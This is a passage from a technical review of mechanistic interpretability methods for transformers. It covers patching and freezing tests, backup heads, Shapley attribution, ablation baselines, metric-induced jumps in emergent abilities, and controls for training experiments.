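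Ranking heads by patching can miss important ones in either direction. Patching the altered activation into the original run gives backup name movers low scores because a negative interaction hides their effect. Patching the original activation into the altered run gives near-zero scores to heads that detect repeated names, because they depend on other heads being active. Adding up individual scores also doesn't give the effect of removing several heads together. In GPT-2 small, removing all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while removing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

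Large interactions are likely at an activation boundary, because the later computation curves strongly on either side of it. But the two sides curve in opposite directions, so their contributions can cancel. In the worked example with one attention block and one MLP, patching attention's output between $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.6$ changes the result by 0.76 in both directions. The interaction is exactly zero, even though most of attention's effect passes through the MLP. An interaction near zero is therefore weak evidence that two components act independently.

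### Testing pairs, subsets and connections

More thorough tests need more runs. GPT-2 Large has 36 attention blocks and 36 MLPs, so testing each one individually takes 72 interpolations of perhaps 50 steps each.

| Test | Interpolations for 72 blocks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one block | 72 | Blocks that have a substitute |
| Leave only one block free | 72 | Blocks that need a partner |
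| Freeze every pair | 2,556 | Effects that involve three or more blocks |
| Freeze each connection separately | 2,628 | Effects that use several connections |
| Test every subset | $2^{72}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$ | None, for the chosen frozen values |

Testing pairs is most useful when there are few components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examines all 45 pairs of ten heads in the name task. It scores synergy, where two heads achieve more together, separately from redundancy, where one can replace the other. This keeps the two from cancelling out, as they can in a single interaction score. The most redundant pair was a head that detects repeated names and an induction head, which scored 0.226 for redundancy and 0 for synergy. Some heads, including one of the name movers, hardly mattered when tested alone but contributed in pairs.

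Researchers who already suspect one group of components can use a method that takes fewer measurements than testing every pair. Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the suspected group removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This takes two measurements for each of the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the name movers, plus two shared reference runs. The ranking found the documented backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665.

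Some failures to detect backup components are provably unavoidable. A completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on those quantities can distinguish them. The conditional test requires someone to supply the right group of heads first. With other groups of three heads that did similar damage when ablated, its AUC fell to about 0.40. On other behaviours, its ranking correlated only weakly with measured repair, at 0.12 on average.

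Freezing a single connection, as in path patching, shows which route an effect takes. Gupta and colleagues cut the connections from the removed heads to the backups in Pythia 410M. The backups no longer increased their contribution, so the direct loss of that input had not caused their response. The number of connections to test grows quickly at a finer scale. GPT-2 small has 9,504 connections from one head to a head in a later layer, or 28,512 counting the query, key and value inputs separately.

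Shapley values, an idea from game theory, share the credit over all subsets. Let $v(S)$ be the sharpness when only the components in $S$ can vary. The share of component $i$ among $n$ components is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With two components, a component's share is the average of its effect when the other is frozen and its effect when the other is free. Unlike the separate effects, the shares always add up to the total effect, which is 7 in the opening table. If the boundary needs only the MLPs, they get 6.5 and attention gets 0.5. But each kind gets 3.5 whether either one is enough or both are necessary. Because the shares don't show whether the components replace each other or work together, a researcher should report the interaction alongside them.

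Calculating exact Shapley values for $n$ components needs $2^n$ runs, which is impossible for 72 blocks. Gong and colleagues mention *Neuron Shapley*, by Ghorbani and Zou (2020), which averages over many subsets. Grouping components also reduces the number of runs. Dividing the attention blocks and the MLPs each into four ranges of depth gives eight groups and 256 subsets. Grouping would also suit effects spread over neighbouring layers, such as massive activations that build up in stages, though it cannot separate the layers within a group.

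### Attribution without interventions

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes UNPACK, a method that needs no frozen or ablated runs. It uses one ordinary forward pass and holds every attention weight and MLP neuron activation at its value from that pass. The score that selects a position or neuron is then a sum of contributions from earlier components.

The calculation works backwards from the logit of a chosen token. It first credits each component with its direct contribution to that logit. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head read from, and an MLP's credit among its neurons, in proportion to what each supplied. It then passes that credit to the earlier components that helped to select the position or neuron. For a head, one third of the credit goes through each of the query, key and value. This continues back to the input tokens.

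A related score measures how strongly components feed later blocks. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it predicted the damage from cutting those connections, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. UNPACK also recovered three known connections in GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task.

The method needs only one pass, but it doesn't support causal claims. A component can contribute a lot to a calculation that would have reached the same answer without it. Chen and colleagues found that the method gave first-layer components high credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained the task. They noticed this only by comparing the results with those from matched prompts in which no name was repeated, and not every task has such a comparison. They also treat LayerNorm's scaling factor as a constant.

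UNPACK holds the selections made by each softmax and activation function fixed. This is a serious limitation for studying sudden transitions, because these functions create a boundary by changing their selections as the input moves. Running UNPACK at every step of an interpolation could show where the credit shifts, but not whether the output would still jump if one block were frozen. It would also give no credit to a backup component that writes nothing in the ordinary run. UNPACK could narrow down which connections to freeze, provided that the researcher also tests some that it ranks low.

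## When does the test itself create or distort the effect?

Even without redundancy or self-repair, a freezing test can mislead if the fixed value puts later blocks in a state that did not occur in training. A large change in the output may then be due to damage from the replacement rather than the importance of the frozen block.

### How much of the damage is lost information?

Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on the task where the model has to supply the right name. They replaced the output of each attention head and MLP block with several kinds of value, including the optimal constant, the fixed value that does the least damage. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampled values.

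None of these replacements carries information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing, the misleading information that a replacement adds. On this account, spoofing caused about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

The optimal constant does the least damage by definition, so only the size of the gap is informative. The ranking of components depended less on the method. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one they got by patching in activations from the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the optimal constant, 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero. Mean ablation can therefore greatly exaggerate a component's importance and still rank components fairly well.

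*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark of methods for finding the circuit behind a behaviour, found no practical advantage for optimal constants. It scored each method by how far its circuits' behaviour differed from the full model's, so 0 is the best score. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with activations from altered prompts.

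This test favoured altered prompts, because the scoring also replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from such prompts. The benchmark also simplified how it learned optimal constants by not adjusting them to each circuit. One model was built to contain a known circuit, so the researchers could check directly whether a method found the right connections. Altered prompts did slightly worse than the other two in that model. Optimal constants may therefore be no better for finding circuits, but the benchmark did not test how much of the damage from mean ablation is misleading.

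### Zeros, means and shuffled values

Setting activations to zero can greatly overstate how much a model depends on their exact values. Some image models have registers, which are extra token positions that don't correspond to any part of the image. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, set DINOv3's registers to zero, and its classification accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. When they instead used average values or registers from other images, accuracy stayed at about 62%. The model needed plausible vectors at those positions, but they didn't have to be computed from the image being classified.

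Zero can still be the right choice. For example, an average would have left the massive activation in Llama 3 8B in place. But in an interpolation, only the part of a block's output that varies along the path can contribute to a boundary, so a value close to the block's usual output is better.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, paired each mean ablation with a control to separate the effect of losing a block's content from the effect of disturbing the network. They took the change that the ablation makes to the block's output, shuffled its coordinates and added it instead, so the disturbance had the same size but no relation to what the block had computed. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer, the real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled ones. In the smallest MambaVision model, which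 combines attention with another kind of block, the average difference was within 0.05 points of zero, but removing a single block from that model did little harm anyway, which left little room for a difference.

When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type from MambaVision models, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes to the same blocks compounded much less, so the size of the disturbance did not explain most of the damage in that case. This is some reassurance about freezing all blocks of one kind.

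The same control could be used in a freezing test. If a shuffled change of equal size also destroyed the boundary, losing the boundary under freezing would be weak evidence that it depended on the frozen block. In models with massive activations, shuffling could itself be too disruptive because it moves very large values into coordinates that are normally small. Kousar and Zia also tried flipping the signs of random coordinates, which avoids this problem.

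An intervention can put the model in an unnatural state without making it fail. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives artificial examples in which an intervention activates a hidden pathway and the model then behaves exactly as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

### Averages taken across a boundary

Averaging a block's output over an interpolation can produce an unnatural value even if every output in the average is natural. Suppose an attention block writes −1 in some direction on the first plateau and +1 on the second, with the boundary at the midpoint, and a later MLP makes a step in the output only when it reads a value near −1 or +1. The average is 0, which the attention block writes only while it crosses the boundary. Freezing attention at 0 removes the step, but freezing it at −1 or +1 does not, so the step doesn't require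 attention to vary. Testing only with the average would wrongly suggest that it does.

The average also depends on where the path begins and ends. If the boundary lies a fifth of the way along, the average is 0.6, and the same test might give a different result.

A simple check would be to run the test twice, freezing each block first at its output for $\alpha = 0$ and then at its output for $\alpha = 1$. The frozen model matches the ordinary one exactly at the chosen endpoint, because each frozen output is what the block would produce there anyway. If the blocks are frozen at their average output over the path, the models may not match at either endpoint. Only reasoning supports this check, since Shinkle and Heimersheim report results only for the average.

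If the boundary remains when the blocks are frozen at each endpoint's outputs but disappears when they are frozen at the average, the averaging probably removed it. If it remains for only one endpoint, the rest of the model can produce the boundary only when the frozen blocks have that endpoint's outputs. Both endpoint runs still leave some conflict, because at the far end of the path the frozen outputs belong to the other prompt.

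In GPT-2 Large, the boundary survived when attention was frozen at its average. An unnatural value seems more likely to destroy a boundary than to preserve its shape. The check is more important for the run with frozen MLPs, because the boundary disappeared there and each of the 36 averages may have mixed two different outputs.

### The answer depends on the comparison

Two researchers can patch the same block in the same model and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different pairs of inputs. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama 2 7B recognises a word split into two tokens. They compared the residual stream at the second token, near the end of the model, with the residual stream for the same word as a single token. They used the similarity between the two to measure how well the model had reassembled the word.

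Each test paired a word that the model reassembled well with one that it reassembled badly. Some pairs shared their first token, like "fo-lder" and "fo-od", and others shared their last, like "po-or" and "err-or". Busigin and Pinter took a block's output at the second token in the good run and patched it into the bad run. They measured how much of the gap between the two runs this closed, where 100% means the good word had fully appeared.

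| Shared token | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by the best MLP |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |
| Last | 53% | 28% (layer 2) |

When both runs have the same first token, attention brings nearly the same information to the second token, so patching attention's output changes almost nothing, even if the model needs attention. When the runs share the second token instead, they differ only in what attention brings from the first, and attention appears to cause most of the effect. Busigin and Pinter used both kinds of pair to show that attention carries information about the first token and the MLP combines it with the second. The house prompts in the GPT-2 Large experiment resemble the pairs with a shared first token, because they differ only in the last token.

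Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP by factors from 0 to 4. The quality of the reassembled word changed smoothly, and they conclude that the MLP does not work by discrete retrieval. But scaling the MLP's output tests how later blocks respond to it. The MLP could still have a sharp threshold in its response to its own input, and detecting one would require varying that input.

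The texts used for scoring can also distort the result. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) perturbed either the early or the late layers of three models and measured how well each model predicted a token three positions ahead. The early layers seemed to matter more, relative to the late ones, for school mathematics than for encyclopedia articles. This difference came entirely from blank spaces, which are often separate tokens in the mathematical text, and it reversed in all three models when the blank spaces were left out.

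The perturbation itself made the late layers look unimportant for mathematics. It caused the models to predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the mathematical text, whatever the right answer was, which raised their accuracy on spaces from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. Freezing could mislead in a similar way if the frozen model falls back on one common token, because its output would stay flat along an interpolation even if a boundary remained inside the model.

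### Jumps made by the score

Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, it gets all $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$. For ten tokens, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.95 raises this probability from 0.11 to 0.60, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 0.5.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this formula to question reports that abilities appear suddenly as language models get larger. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but GPT-3 models fitted the pattern well. On arithmetic problems, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, while the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. Small test sets also made abilities seem to appear suddenly. With more test problems, even the small models did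 better than chance.

Later papers agree that the choice of score can create jumps, but dispute that it explains all of them. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that counting wrong tokens barely separates easy questions from hard ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with continuous scores, such as the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes sharp transitions in fact learning that also appear in the validation loss.

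The drops in the induction and biography experiments appear in the loss itself, so an all-or-nothing score cannot explain them. But in a test of what causes the drops, such a score can make a component with a moderate effect look almost indispensable. For example, if freezing the component lowers per-token accuracy from 0.95 to 0.8, a ten-token exact-match score falls from 0.60 to 0.11.

Interpolations have the same problem. The model's top choice flips at a single point even if the logits of two tokens cross along straight lines. Probabilities change more smoothly, but still not in a straight line. If the difference between two logits rises steadily from −10 to +10, and no other token matters, the probability of one token goes from 10% to 90% in the middle 22% of the path. Measuring the logits directly avoids this distortion.

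### Controls for training experiments

Freezing weights leaves fewer parameters to train, and this alone can delay a drop in loss. Suppose a model's output is the sum of ten weights that start at zero, the right answer is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Under gradient descent, the output reaches one half after 0.069 time units. Freezing any five weights at zero doubles this to 0.139, so the delay doesn't show that the frozen five have a special role.

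Freezing one component can also speed up training in the rest of the model. Many training runs cap the total size of the gradient. If the frozen component used to contribute much of that total, the cap shrinks the other gradients less, and the remaining components take larger steps.

A researcher should therefore also freeze an unrelated component with about as many parameters, using weights from the same stage of training. In the experiments on the sum task, the run with a frozen MLP was close to this control, and it kept its plateau. Choosing an unrelated component is difficult because one that the finished model doesn't use may still have mattered earlier in training, so using several different controls is safer than relying on one.

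Random variation between runs is another reason for caution. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous score based on the loss.

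A split like the one Zhao and colleagues found would make it unreliable to compare a single frozen run with a single unfrozen one, though they did not freeze components or study when a drop occurs within a run. If half of all runs show a drop before training ends and freezing has no effect, one frozen and one unfrozen run will still disagree half the time. With five of each, the chance that every unfrozen run drops and no frozen run does is 1 in 1,024.

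The frozen, unfrozen and control runs should start with the same weights in every part that is still trained, and use the data in the same order. The results should include runs in which the loss never drops. Leaving them out could hide the effect of a freeze that prevents the drop in most runs but doesn't delay it in the others.
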